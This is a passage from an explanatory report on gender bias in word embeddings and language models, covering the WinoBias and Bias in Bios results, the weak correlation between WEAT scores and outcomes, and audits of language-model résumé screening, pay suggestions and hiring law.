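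Training a program purely for accuracy encourages this behaviour. When 85% of surgeons are men, "she" is evidence that a biography is not a surgeon's. Using that evidence reduces the total number of errors but makes the program more likely to misclassify female surgeons. Some of the resulting mistakes follow familiar stereotypes. The word-list program identified some female rappers correctly only after the gendered words in their biographies were swapped for male ones. Before the swap, it had labelled 14.7% of them as models. Among male paralegals whom it identified correctly only after a swap to female words, it had labelled 7.1% as attorneys.

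Deleting the gender words from the biographies narrowed the gaps and left accuracy about the same, but the gaps still correlated with each job's sex ratio. A separate classifier could still predict a person's gender from the remaining words. It was correct in 65.5% to 68.2% of cases, against 50% by chance, and relied most on words such as "women", "husband" and "mother".

One small experiment in the appendix shows the effect of the word vectors themselves. The researchers trained the neural network on biographies without gender words such as "she", then tested it on biographies that contained them. The network gave "she" a great deal of weight, more than a network trained with the word did. It could do this because the fastText vector for "she" resembles those of words it had already learned to use. A word-list program has no weight for a word absent from its training biographies.

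### Which job a pronoun refers to

Coreference resolution is the task of working out which words in a text refer to the same person. In "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients", the pronoun refers to the physician whether it is "he" or "she". In *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2018) introduced WinoBias, a test set of 3,160 such sentences. It covers 40 occupations and uses official US figures to class each as stereotypically male or female. For example, it classes "CEO" as male because only 39% of CEOs in those figures are women.

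Half the sentences (type 1) can be solved only by knowing how the world works, as in the example. In the other half (type 2), grammar also points to the answer. The researchers tested three systems on both types, with pronouns that matched the stereotype for the job and pronouns that went against it. The scores are F1, which combines precision and recall into one number out of 100:

| System | Type 1, matching / against | Gap | Type 2, matching / against | Gap |
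|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules | 76.7 / 37.5 | 39.2 | 50.5 / 29.2 | 21.3 |
| Statistical features | 66.7 / 56.0 | 10.6 | 73.0 / 57.4 | 15.7 |
| Neural network with GloVe vectors | 76.0 / 49.4 | 26.6 | 88.7 / 75.2 | 13.5 |

The average gap was 21.1 points. *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution* (2018), a separate paper with the same main title, introduced a similar test called Winogender. It also found bias in three systems, and the bias for each occupation correlated with employment statistics.

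Zhao and colleagues then replaced people's names with neutral codes, which brought the neural system's gaps to 21.3 and 16.1 points. Next they changed only the word vectors, retraining the system with GloVe vectors that had gone through Bolukbasi and colleagues' procedure for removing gender. The type 1 gap fell to 7.9 points and the type 2 gap to 0.9, while accuracy on an ordinary benchmark stayed the same. This is good evidence that gender in word vectors can cause biased results.

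Word embeddings are only one source of gender bias in coreference systems. The rule-based system has the largest gaps even though it uses no word vectors. The feature-based system relied on lists of how often each noun occurs in male and female contexts, and balancing those lists cut its type 1 gap from 9.1 points to 0.2. The standard training corpus, OntoNotes, is also lopsided. Over 80% of the people it refers to with a gendered pronoun are male, and references to men are more than twice as likely as references to women to include a job title.

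WinoBias also makes the problem look larger than it would be in everyday text. When Zhao and colleagues swapped the genders throughout ordinary OntoNotes documents, the neural system lost only half a point and the feature-based system one point. The systems rely on stereotypes when other evidence is weak, but ordinary documents contain plenty of other clues.

### Sentiment, translation and search

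Sentiment analysis software estimates whether a text is positive or negative. In *Good Secretaries, Bad Truck Drivers?*, Bhaskaran and Bhallamudi (2019) tested three such programs on 800 neutral sentences that combine a person with a job, such as "This girl is a pilot". All three had been trained on film reviews. A simple word-based program gave sentences about women a higher probability of being positive than sentences about men, by 0.035 on average. A network using GloVe vectors also gave sentences about women a higher probability, by 0.077, while BERT gave sentences about men a higher one, by 0.040.

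The first two results match the reviews, in which sentences with female nouns were somewhat more positive than those with male nouns (0.599 against 0.535). The researchers suggest that BERT may score men higher because of its earlier training on a much larger body of text. However, one of their 20 noun pairs, "spinster" and "bachelor", differed by 0.404 and alone accounts for half of BERT's average gap. Jobs also seem to matter, because women scored 0.039 higher than men across the same 20 pairs when the sentence ended in "person" instead of a job.

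BERT was most favourable to women, relative to men, when they were pilots and least favourable when they were flight attendants, which a simple stereotype would not produce. Scores differed far more between jobs than between women and men. BERT gave "scientist" an average of 0.99 and "truck driver" 0.34. "Secretary" scored well in the two simpler programs because the reviews included praise for the 2002 film *Secretary*, a result that the word's gender association would not predict.

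Translation programs sometimes have to supply a gender that the original text doesn't specify. Turkish, for example, has one pronoun, "o", for both "he" and "she". Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan noted in 2017 that Google Translate turned "O bir doktor. O bir hemşire." into "He is a doctor. She is a nurse." Those sentences contain no other evidence of gender, and stereotypes have the most influence when such evidence is missing. Word vectors were not necessarily the cause, because a system that learns from pairs of translated texts will pick whichever pronoun human translators used more often with "doctor", whatever the geometry of its vectors. The problem also occurs in translation from English into Spanish, where "nurse" must become either "enfermera" or "enfermero". *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* cites research that uses such gender marking in translations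 to detect bias.

For search, the best-known example is still a hypothetical one from Bolukbasi and colleagues, in which John's page ranks above Mary's. The pages differ only in the names, so a difference in similarity in the fourth decimal place is enough to determine their order. Measuring how often a name affects the ranking of real pages would require running real queries over real profiles, swapping the names and counting how many profiles change rank.

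### The same tests on newer models

The systems above are now historical. Newer language models do better on sentences with a clear answer, but many still follow the stereotype when the sentence is hard. In October 2026, Marcuzzi, Christoph and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Impact of Learner Errors on Social Bias*, gave five open models WinoBias sentences and asked which of two people the pronoun referred to. They also added mistakes typical of people learning English. The gaps are in percentage points of accuracy, so they are not directly comparable with the F1 gaps of 2018. The last column comes from a different test, in which the model had to award some benefit or opportunity to a man or a woman:

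| Model | WinoBias gap | Gap with errors at a rate of 30% | Preference for women when awarding a benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.2 | 34.4 | 22.9 |
| Mistral 3.2 24B | 16.0 | 22.2 | 37.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 20.0 | 22.9 | 0.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 11.5 | 16.7 | 9.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 6.7 | 12.2 | 10.2 |

The learner errors make the sentences harder to understand, and all five models then rely more on the stereotype. All five also chose women for the benefit at least as often as men, and Mistral chose women much more often. A model can therefore follow stereotypes about who does which job and still favour women when choosing who receives a benefit.

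Results also depend on the type of sentence. *Bias after Prompting* (Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025) reports accuracy separately for sentences in which grammar shows whom the pronoun refers to. On these sentences, Llama 3 70B was right 99.0% of the time when the pronoun matched the stereotype and 97.0% when it did not. For Falcon 40B the figures were 98.3% and 87.3%. The researchers also measured how much a model's choice of occupation shifted when the pronoun changed from male to female. For Llama 3 70B the average shift was 3 percentage points on the sentences that grammar resolves and 17 on the others.

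The format of the question also affects the results. *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (2026) turned WinoBias into a fill-in-the-blank task with sentences such as "The developer argued with the designer because ___ did not like the design". Llama 3.1 chose the stereotyped option 62.6% of the time, and the later Llama 3.2 chose it 95.7% of the time. *Winogender* results also depend on context. In *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models* (2026), adding one earlier sentence about the same two people with a male or female pronoun changed the pronoun probabilities in every model tested.

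*Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers* (2026) tested 16 small open models on the biographies without training them for the task. It measured bias as the share of women whose predicted job would have to change for women and men to get the same mix of predictions. The smallest Qwen 2.5 model was right 47.1% of the time and scored 28.3% on this measure. That score can't be compared with a gap in true positive rates, because even a perfect classifier would score above zero if the women and men in the data do different jobs. A program that always answered "professor" would score zero and be right 30.0% of the time, slightly more often than one of the language models tested (28.7%).

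Two tests of gender bias can also give different results for the same model. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) examined 16 reward models, which score candidate answers during chatbot training. Six had no detectable gender bias on Winogender, but three of those favored gender stereotypes on StereoSet, a collection of stereotyped and unstereotyped sentences. The correlation between the models' rankings on the two tests was 0.38, which could be due to chance with only 16 models.

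Most of these are open models from 2024 and 2025, well behind the strongest systems of late 2026. Within the Qwen family, larger models show a smaller gap, so the strongest models may do better, but three models from one developer are weak evidence for that. A good score would also be hard to interpret. The survey *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) warns that recent models may have been trained on WinoBias and could have learned the answers.

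### Do association scores predict these results?

In 2020, *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* looked for a link between WEAT scores and outcome measures. The researchers trained word2vec and fastText vectors, making some versions less biased and others more biased. To do this, they either removed stereotyped or unstereotyped sentences from the training text, or moved selected words closer together or further apart after training. They fed each version into a coreference system or a hate speech detector and compared its WEAT score with the gap in results. The hate speech experiments covered English and Spanish.

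WEAT did not correlate consistently with bias in these tasks. In coreference, the correlation was moderate and positive with word2vec, but there was none with fastText. For English hate speech, the two ways of changing the vectors led to opposite correlations with the recall gap. In Spanish, gender bias never correlated positively with WEAT. Before the vectors were changed, the hate speech detector's precision, meaning the share of flagged tweets that really were hateful, was 10 points higher for tweets aimed at men than for those aimed at women with fastText, but 4 points lower with word2vec.

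The study has a weakness, however. Its WEAT tests compared career with family, maths with arts and science with arts, while WinoBias is about nurses, carpenters and other jobs. A poor match between the two could mean only that they measure different stereotypes. Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, repeated the English experiments with word lists taken from the outcome tests themselves. For coreference, they used the WinoBias occupations as target words and "he", "him", "she" and "her" as attribute words. For hate speech, they used male and female words and words typical of hateful and harmless tweets. They made 45 sets of vectors with different amounts of bias and calculated rank correlations:

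| Outcome measure | WEAT with matched words | WEAT with the original lists |
|---|---|---|
| WinoBias gap | 0.83 to 0.91 | −0.22 to 0.11 |
| Gender gap in hate speech detection | −0.14 to 0.33 | −0.25 to 0.24 |

Matching the words produced a strong correlation for coreference, where there had been almost none, but made little difference for hate speech. Katô and Miyao suggest that this is because WinoBias tests which job goes with "he" or "she", which is close to what WEAT measures, whereas a hate speech detector has to use the whole tweet, since a hateful word doesn't necessarily make a tweet hateful.

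The strong correlations came from tests in which Katô and Miyao matched the words in the adjustments as well as in the measurement. They created different levels of bias by moving the WinoBias occupations and similar words towards or away from male and female words. Their result shows that deliberately changing the gender of "carpenter" and "nurse" in the vectors also changes a coreference system built on them, which agrees with what Zhao and colleagues found when they replaced the vectors. It is less clear that WEAT could rank embeddings that differ for ordinary reasons, such as their training text. A WEAT score of zero also wasn't enough for a fair result, because the gap on WinoBias was still around 0.1 in F1, or 10 points on the scale Zhao and colleagues used.

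For contextual models, a correlation between a bias measurement and outcomes can disappear when the measurement uses different text. In *Choose Your Lenses*, Orgad and Belinkov (2022) trained versions of RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, to predict occupations from the *Bias in Bios* data. They then measured how easily a classifier could extract gender from each version's internal vectors. When they used the biographies for this measurement, it accounted for 57% of the variation in one outcome measure (r² = 0.567). It accounted for 2.5% of the variation in the same outcome, across the same models, when they used WinoBias sentences.

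Outcome measures can also be unreliable, because some depend on the mix of women and men in the test. Orgad and Belinkov also compared the original test biographies with a version that had equal numbers of women and men in each job. The correlation between the true positive rate gap and the share of women in the job hardly changed (0.78 and 0.75), but for the precision gap it went from 0.71 to −0.89. Suppose a program correctly labels 720 of 900 female nurses and 80 of 100 male nurses, and wrongly labels 30 other women and 10 other men as nurses. Its precision is 720/750, or 96%, for women and 80/90, or 89%, for men. If the test had only 100 female nurses, the program would find 80 of them, and its precision for women would drop to 80/110, or 73%. The same program would then seem to do worse for women instead of men. An association score is unlikely to predict a gap that can change sign in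 this way.

Delobelle, Tokpo and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers*, compared several association scores for BERT and similar models with each other and with results on the biographies. Some agreed closely with the biography results, including a variant of WEAT that uses the word's own vector in a sentence. Others, such as the score from CrowS-Pairs, a collection of paired sentences, agreed less. With only five models, even a strong correlation could be due to chance. A more worrying result came from the templates "There is the ___" and "The ___ is there", which contain the same words and have almost no meaning of their own. Bias scores from the two were very slightly negatively correlated when the researchers used BERT's vector for the whole sentence. Scores were more stable when they used the vector of the inserted word.

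The main evidence on the other side comes from Sivakumar and colleagues, who compared a language model's bias before prompting, based on the probabilities it gives to each continuation of a WinoBias sentence, with its bias when a prompt asks the question directly. Across 40 occupations, the correlation was at least 0.94 in every model they tested. This is convincing evidence that rewording a task as a question leaves a model's occupational stereotypes in place. But because both measurements use the same sentences and formula, the result doesn't show that a WEAT score, or any other measure on the vectors, would predict how the model treats job applicants.

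### Strong associations with almost no effect on decisions

*Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, August 2026) examines whether models with stronger associations also make more biased decisions. It measures associations and decisions separately in recent commercial and open models, using Chilean surnames, some of which suggest an upper-class background. The study is about class rather than gender and obtains the associations through prompts rather than vectors, but the same question applies to gender bias in word embeddings.

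There were 30 surnames: ten associated with the elite, ten common ones, and ten rare ones to check that the models weren't simply reacting to unusual names. To measure association, the study asked each model to divide 100 points among universities or schools of different prestige, given only a surname. To measure decisions, it created 192 applicant profiles for university places, jobs, research fellowships and legal aid, and had the models score the same profile under different names. Eight models answered 1,032 prompts each. For each model, the table has the average for elite surnames minus the average for common ones:

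| Model | Association (points out of 100) | Decision (score points) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 62.10 | −0.010 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 53.60 | 0.052 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 41.75 | −0.068 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 40.80 | −1.365 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 36.85 | 0.536 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.00 | −0.026 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 7.00 | 0.146 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 6.00 | −1.266 |

For five models, the study ruled out an effect on decisions larger than a tenth of a standard deviation in either direction. Only Llama 4 Maverick significantly favoured elite names, by 0.146 points, and it had one of the weakest associations. The correlation between the two columns was 0.201 (p = 0.633), and 0.065 when the study compared individual pairs of surnames within models.

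Eight models are too few to establish that there is no relationship. By the standard formula, the 95% confidence interval around 0.201 runs from about −0.59 to 0.79. A correlation is also hard to detect when nearly all the decision effects are close to zero. The results for individual models are more persuasive than the correlation. Gemini 3.6 Flash strongly associated elite surnames with prestigious institutions, but its scores for otherwise identical applicants barely differed.

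The study's design may have helped the models ignore the names. Each profile contained four kinds of relevant evidence, and most prompts stated how much weight to give each one. Good evidence leaves less room for a stereotype, as it does with pronouns in ordinary documents. The study also found no significant advantage for elite names when prompts left out the weights. It did not test profiles with little information, where an effect seems more likely. The project also skipped its planned checks, which included repeated runs and prompts in English, because it had already exceeded its budget.

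Qwen 3.7 Max also scored applicants lower when their profile included a surname than when it had none, by 2.74 points for elite names, 3.28 for common names and 5.81 for rare names. Comparing elite names with common ones would not reveal this effect, and neither would an association score for elite status.

### What a low association score allows one to say

Suppose a company reports a WEAT effect size near zero for two lists of job titles, one stereotypically male and one stereotypically female. This means that, in its vectors, the two lists don't differ much on average in their association with the gender words it chose. If the company uses static vectors to resolve pronouns and the lists contain the jobs that matter, Katô and Miyao's results also make it likely that the system is less biased than a similar one with a high score, but the company still couldn't say that the bias is gone.

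For other uses, the score is weak evidence. A program that sorts biographies can learn its bias from the biographies, and a hate speech detector depends on much more than the position of single words. A high score is equally weak evidence of unfair decisions, as Gemini's answers about surnames suggest. To claim that a system treats women and men alike, the company would have to run it on actual inputs, change the names and pronouns, and count the results that change. It would also need to compare error rates for real women and men, because the *Bias in Bios* classifiers still had gaps between women and men after names and pronouns were removed.

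## Résumé screening and hiring recommendations

Researchers have run this kind of test most often on hiring software. They submit the same résumé under a woman's name and a man's, then compare the results. Social scientists had already tested human employers this way by sending invented applications to real job advertisements. Some audits of language models find that the models favour women, while others find that they favour men. A study from November 2026 found almost no difference on average, but the models favoured women in some jobs and men in others.

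### Two ways to rank applicants

Some screening software ranks résumés by the cosine similarity between each résumé's embedding and the job advertisement's. Gender can affect the ranking through the applicant's name, other words in the résumé and the wording of the advertisement.

If the text embedding is a plain average of word vectors, the formula for the biography classifier applies here too, with the advertisement's vector in place of the learned weights. Suppose the dot products of "John" and "Mary" with that vector differ by 0.2 and the résumé has 400 words. Replacing one name with the other then changes the score by 0.2/400 = 0.0005. This could reorder two almost identical résumés but is unlikely to reorder two applicants with different experience. In current embedding models, the name also affects the vectors of the words around it, so the effect could be larger and has to be measured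 by testing.

Other words can also reveal gender, such as mentions of a women's rowing team or maternity leave. Employers may notice such signals themselves. *Gender differences in resume language and gender gaps in salary expectations* cites evidence that women who use less feminine language in cover letters are less likely to get male-dominated jobs.

The other design gives a language model the advertisement and the résumé and asks it for a score, a yes or no, or a choice between applicants. The same words can reveal gender to the model, but its answer also depends on how the developer trained it to avoid prejudice and on the employer's instructions. The employer can include an instruction to be fair, which isn't possible with cosine similarity.

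Applicants now also use language models, which can disrupt similarity rankings. Pappalardo (2026), in *Resume optimization with large language models disrupts candidate rankings in recruitment*, simulated this with real résumés and job postings from before ChatGPT. Three open models rewrote the résumés to suit the postings. A single rewrite replaced more than half of the top five candidates in a pool of 20. Between 37% and 74% of the rewritten sentences contained something the original didn't support. Removing this material undid nearly all of the gain in similarity, but more than a third of the original top five still lost their places. The simulation didn't examine gender, but rewriting could introduce a gender gap if a model chooses different words for women and men.

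### Amazon's tool and an early embedding audit

The best-known failure is a recruiting tool that Amazon built and abandoned in the 2010s. Cross (2026) reports in *AI Bias Against Women Scales Existing Inequalities* that the tool learned from a decade of hiring data, mostly about men, and marked down résumés containing the word "women's".

Like the word-list classifier for biographies, a program that learns from past hiring decisions can become biased without using a word embedding. It can give a negative weight to any word that was rarer among the people a company hired. The case is good evidence that biased hiring records can produce a biased tool, but weak evidence about the geometry of word vectors.

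Wilson and Caliskan (2024) tested embeddings directly by treating screening as a search, with the job description as the query and the résumés as the documents. They ranked the résumés with several text-embedding models built from language models. They used more than 500 public résumés and nine occupations, and varied the names to suggest the applicant's gender and race. The models favoured names associated with white people in 85% of comparisons. In Science News Explores' *AI job-screening tools are very prejudiced, study finds*, Wilson says that the models also generally preferred men. Black men did worst, although she had thought Black women might because of the preference for men.

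The length of the documents and the frequency of the names in ordinary text also affected which résumés the models selected. Length may matter because the averaging formula gives a name more weight in a short text. A common name and a rare one may get different scores for reasons unrelated to gender, so an audit has to match its names for frequency or use many of them.

### Audits that disagree

An, Huang and colleagues summarise their study of language models that score job applicants in VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025). They built about 361,000 résumés by combining randomly drawn work experience, education and skills with names that suggested gender and race. Five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored the résumés from 0 to 100. All five gave women higher scores than equally qualified men. The average difference was 0.45 points for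 GPT-3.5 Turbo.

That average combines a 0.22-point advantage for women over men among white applicants with a 0.68-point advantage among Black applicants. Compared with white men, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored Black women 0.38 points higher and Black men 0.30 points lower. Much of the apparent preference for women therefore comes from lower scores for Black men, who also did worst in the embedding audit.

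Differences this small matter only near a cut-off. If an employer advances everyone who scores at least 80 (about 35% of these applicants), the chance of advancing rises by 1.4 percentage points for white women and 1.7 for Black women, and falls by 1.4 for Black men. An and colleagues extrapolate this to hundreds of thousands of American workers. Their estimate is closer to an illustration than a forecast, because it depends on employers using the same cut-off and on very wide use of such tools.

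In *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, Rozado (2026) had language models write 700 CVs and 700 job descriptions for 70 professions, without names or other signs of gender. He then gave each of 22 models a job description and two CVs, one under a woman's name and one under a man's, and had it pick the better candidate. He repeated each comparison with the names swapped.

The models chose the woman in 56.9% of 30,690 decisions, and every model chose women more often than men. A model that ignored names would pick the same CV after the names were swapped, giving the woman and the man one win each. The 56.9% figure means that the share of pairs in which the woman won both times was about 14 percentage points higher than the share in which the man did. Most models also tended to choose whichever candidate came first. Always choosing the first CV would also give each candidate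 one win, so this tendency may have hidden some of the effect of the names.

Adding a line that stated the applicant's gender strengthened the preference for women. When Rozado replaced the names with "Candidate A" and "Candidate B" and balanced which label went to which CV, the preference disappeared. When the models rated one CV at a time from 1 to 10, women scored only negligibly higher. Bai and colleagues had likewise found more bias when GPT-4 compared two people than when it considered one.

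In *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (2025), Gaebler, Goel and colleagues changed the names and pronouns in real applications for teaching jobs in a large Texas school district. The language models they tested slightly favoured women and applicants who weren't white. The researchers suspect this is due to developers' efforts to correct bias after the main training, but they did not test this explanation.

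A model can also favour women on one question and men on another. Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026), in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, asked models to act as a hiring manager and answer three separate questions about each of 120 real résumés: how qualified the candidate was, whether to hire them and what to pay them. Some versions of the résumés had typically male or female names, and others had neutral names followed by "she/her", "he/him" or "they/them".

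Across all models, women were 14% more likely than men to get the job, and the models generally rated them as better qualified. Yet all the models except GPT-4 and Gemini offered women less pay on average. The study's most quoted figure, 89 cents for every dollar offered to a man, comes from one model (Mistral), one prompt and one industry (consulting). It is the largest gap among more than a thousand combinations of model, prompt, type of name and industry, so chance has probably inflated it. Across all industries the gap was under three cents. The study appeared in 2026 but grew out of a 2024 thesis, and it tested models that are now old, such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 2.

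Gerszberg and colleagues also tried asking the models for reasons and adding a statement about diversity and fairness. Neither reliably reduced bias, and asking for reasons made the models much less likely to hire anyone. However, they define bias as one minus a p-value, so with enough résumés even a trivial difference scores near one. The score measures how detectable a difference is, not how large, so it can't show whether an instruction halved a gap that remained statistically significant.

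In *Who Gets the Callback?*, Sugat Chaturvedi and Rochana Chaturvedi (2025) had medium-sized open models choose between a woman and a man with equal qualifications, and found that most models favoured men. eWeek reports that the study ran more than 40 million simulations with 332,044 real job advertisements from an Indian government portal. The preference for men was stronger for better-paid jobs. Women got fewer callbacks for male-dominated jobs and more for jobs associated with women.

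### Writing, scoring and pay in one experiment

*Automating inequality?*, published in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences (PNAS) on November 16, 2026, examined job applications in which a language model writes the résumé and a language model then evaluates it. The researchers preregistered the study. Elass (2024), in *Generative AI and Labor Market Discrimination*, lists three conditions, in which the model is told that the job seeker is a woman, told that the job seeker is a man, or given no information about gender.

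*Топовые нейросети поймали на сексизме и занижении зарплат женщинам в ИТ* (Antipov, 2026) describes an experiment in which six models wrote 35,280 résumés, 60 per model for each of 98 occupations in the American labour market. Two were open models, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek 3.2, and the others were Grok 4.1, Mistral Large 3, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT 5.4.

The résumés the models wrote differed by gender even before they were scored. Those for women more often stressed friendliness, helping colleagues and taking on extra duties, which rarely lead to promotion. After the researchers removed names, pronouns and other direct signs of gender, a classifier still identified the intended gender from the wording in 81% of cases. As Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026) points out, this figure applies to the generated texts and doesn't show how often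 an employer could guess a real applicant's gender. Guilbeault and colleagues had found a different distortion in an earlier ChatGPT model, which made women younger and less experienced.

When the models scored the résumés, the average difference between women and men was close to zero. Sorting the occupations by their share of women revealed a pattern:

| Measure | Jobs | Women compared with men |
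|---|---|---|
| Score | under 10% women | about 2.7% lower |
| Score | over 80% women | higher by about the same amount |
| Passing the first screen | under 10% women | 4.8 percentage points less likely |
| Suggested pay | average | 1.6% lower |

A 2.7% difference on a score of 80 is about two points. The researchers simulated hiring to estimate how the difference would affect the first screen.

Both stages contributed. The models scored the same document differently when the gender on it changed, and the wording they had used for women and men also affected the scores. A woman applying for a job done mostly by men could therefore be at a disadvantage both when a model writes her résumé and when a model scores it. A man applying for a job done mostly by women would face the reverse.

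The pay results don't cancel out in the same way. When the prompt stated the applicant's gender, the models suggested about $79 a month less for women on average, on a monthly salary of $5,000. In occupations where the real pay gap is especially large, the difference reached about $186, or 3.7%. An applicant who asks a chatbot what salary to request might take the lower figure as an objective valuation and ask for less.

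When names replaced explicit gender labels, five of the six models still suggested lower pay for women in occupations with large pay gaps, while GPT 5.4 tended to suggest higher pay for women. An employer therefore can't assume that a result for one model applies to another, or that a test with gender labels predicts how a model will respond to names.

The researchers also tried to correct the bias. Giving the models detailed information about education and experience made the wording of women's and men's résumés more alike but did not remove the bias in scoring. Asking the models to be gender-neutral changed almost nothing. Telling them to favour women raised women's scores in every kind of occupation, by more than 20% according to SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026). That increase is more than seven times the penalty women faced in the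 most male-dominated jobs. An employer who used this instruction would put men at a large disadvantage in every kind of job, including those where women had not been penalised.

Carlos Carrasco Farré, who teaches AI at Toulouse Business School, told SMC España that many companies rely on such instructions. He also noted that the suggested pay gap is far smaller than the real one. The experiment was in English and used no real vacancies, so it can't show how many people have been denied an interview or underpaid because of a model.

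### How far offsetting effects reconcile the audits

If a model penalises women in male-dominated jobs and men in female-dominated ones, the average gender gap found in an audit of that model depends on which jobs are included. Suppose, for illustration, that the penalty is 2.7% for both and that every job is one kind or the other. With equal numbers of each, there is no average gap. If four-fifths of the jobs are male-dominated, women score 0.8 × 2.7 − 0.2 × 2.7 = 1.6% lower on average. If four-fifths are female-dominated, women score 1.6% higher.

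Carrasco Farré thinks this explains why earlier studies contradicted one another. It explains some of them:

| Audit | Jobs | Average result | Does the favoured gender depend on the job? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An and colleagues | from male-dominated to female-dominated | women favoured | no |
| Rozado | 70 professions | women favoured | – |
| Gaebler and colleagues | teaching in Texas | women slightly favoured | – |
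| Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi | 332,044 advertisements in India | men favoured by most models | yes |
| *Automating inequality?* | 98 US occupations | close to zero | yes |

The small preference for women in Texas fits the pattern, since most American schoolteachers are women. The Indian study found the pattern directly, as did Moreno-Okuno and Zamilpa (2026), who gave a language model more than 14,000 artificial CVs based on the Mexican labour market and switched only the name and stated gender. Women's CVs scored higher when relabelled as men's for traditionally male jobs such as truck driver, and men's CVs scored higher when relabelled as women's for nursing and primary teaching.

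An and colleagues' results don't fit this explanation, because the preference for women persisted in male-dominated occupations, where the pattern predicts a penalty. The choice of jobs also doesn't easily explain Rozado's 56.9%, because his list covers a wide range of professions and all 22 models had a preference in the same direction.

Stating gender outright instead of using names doesn't explain the difference between Rozado's study and *Automating inequality?* either, because an explicit label strengthened the preference for women that Rozado found. The models may be part of the explanation, since those in the PNAS experiment were mostly newer. Testing this would require running the old and new models on the same résumés.

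The audits that use scores roughly agree that the average gender gap is small, but not on whether it changes direction between jobs. Rozado found a clear preference for women when models had to choose between two people, but it almost disappeared when they rated one CV at a time. The average gap in the PNAS experiment was also close to zero, and An and colleagues found a gap of only 0.45 points out of 100.

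An average can also hide bias in software that employers already use. *AI hiring tool disproportionately screened out Asian applicants, study finds* (General, 2026) describes a Stanford-led study of pymetrics, a platform that assesses job applicants. Earlier audits had pooled the results and found no significant racial disparities. The researchers looked at each position separately and calculated that about 29,000 more applications from Asian job seekers would have advanced if Asian applicants had passed at the same rate as the most successful group for each job. The study concerned race and assessments, not gender and résumés.

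None of these comparisons shows whether a model is more biased than the people it might replace. Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci (2024), in *Does Artificial Intelligence Help or Hurt Gender Diversity?*, studied recruitment for technology jobs in two field experiments. Human evaluators rated women lower than men, and the gap closed when they could see scores from an AI tool. A slightly biased tool might therefore still make hiring fairer, depending on the tool, the job and how biased the evaluators already were.

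### The wording of job advertisements

Most audits vary the applicant and keep the advertisement fixed. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, a September 2026 study from the staffing company Recruit, also varied the advertisement. It used 20 advertisements with "agentic" words such as "competitive" and "decisive", and 20 with "communal" words such as "collaborative" and "supportive". Earlier research found agentic wording more common in male-dominated fields and less appealing to women.

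The researchers applied WEAT to two current embedding models, one each from the Gemma and Qwen3 families. They used the advertisements in place of the two lists of target words and kept the usual male and female terms as attribute words. In both models, the agentic advertisements were closer to the male words, with effect sizes from 1.01 to 1.45. This held for the job titles alone and for the full descriptions.

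Six small open chat models then played a recruiter and rated from 1 to 10 how strongly they would recommend each job to a candidate. The candidates' profiles differed only in gender:

| Wording of the advertisement | Women | Men | Women minus men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agentic | 6.72 | 6.85 | −0.13 |
| Communal | 7.53 | 7.11 | +0.42 |

The study describes this as a penalty for women under agentic wording. Women score 0.82 points lower with agentic advertisements than with communal ones, while men's smaller drop isn't statistically significant. But that difference in significance doesn't prove that the two drops differ. Women are also only 0.13 points behind men with agentic advertisements and well ahead with communal ones, which fits a preference for women in caring and cooperative jobs at least as well as a penalty in competitive ones.

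It is also unclear how much of the effect comes from wording. The agentic advertisements had titles such as "Regional Director", and the communal ones had titles such as "Patient Care Coordinator". When the researchers hid the titles, women's scores still differed by 0.69 points, so the titles don't explain the whole effect. But even without a title, a description can show that a job involves patients. A better test would describe the same job in both styles, as the researchers did in their experiment on race, where each pair of advertisements shared a title.

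The embedding results don't explain the recommendations either, because the two come from different models. The study did not rank résumés by similarity. If an employer did, a strongly agentic advertisement might favour résumés with typically male wording, even with names removed. A researcher could measure this effect by ranking the same résumés against two versions of an advertisement and counting how many women enter or leave the shortlist.

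### Legal duties

The European Union's AI Act classifies AI systems used for "recruitment or selection of natural persons" as high-risk. Companies that provide these systems must document how they manage risks and check their data, tell users how the system works, and allow for human oversight. Under the Act as passed in 2024, these duties were to start in August 2026. The European Commission proposed postponing them in November 2025, so they may start later.

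Human oversight may not correct much of the bias in AI hiring recommendations. *Linguistic Triggers* cites an experiment in which 528 people screened résumés with help from a simulated AI that preferred applicants of certain races. They followed its recommendations up to 90% of the time, even when it was moderately biased.

Wilson and Caliskan (2025) note in *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* that few laws in the United States require audits of hiring software. New York City's Local Law 144 is one that does. Under the "four-fifths rule" in federal guidance on discrimination, a selection rate for a protected group below 80% of the majority group's is initial evidence of adverse impact, and the employer must then show that the selection method is relevant to the job.

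Whether a gap like the one in the PNAS experiment would break this rule depends on how selective the employer is. If 50% of men pass the first screen and the rate for women is 4.8 percentage points lower, the ratio is 45.2/50, or 90%, and the system passes. If only 20% of men pass, the same gap gives 15.2/20, or 76%, and the system fails. The gap would also change with the cut-off, so auditors would need to test the system at the employer's actual cut-off. Carrasco Farré argues that European audits should examine each occupation separately, because an audit of averages across occupations could approve a system that disadvantages women in some jobs and men in others.

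## Removing the gender direction from vectors

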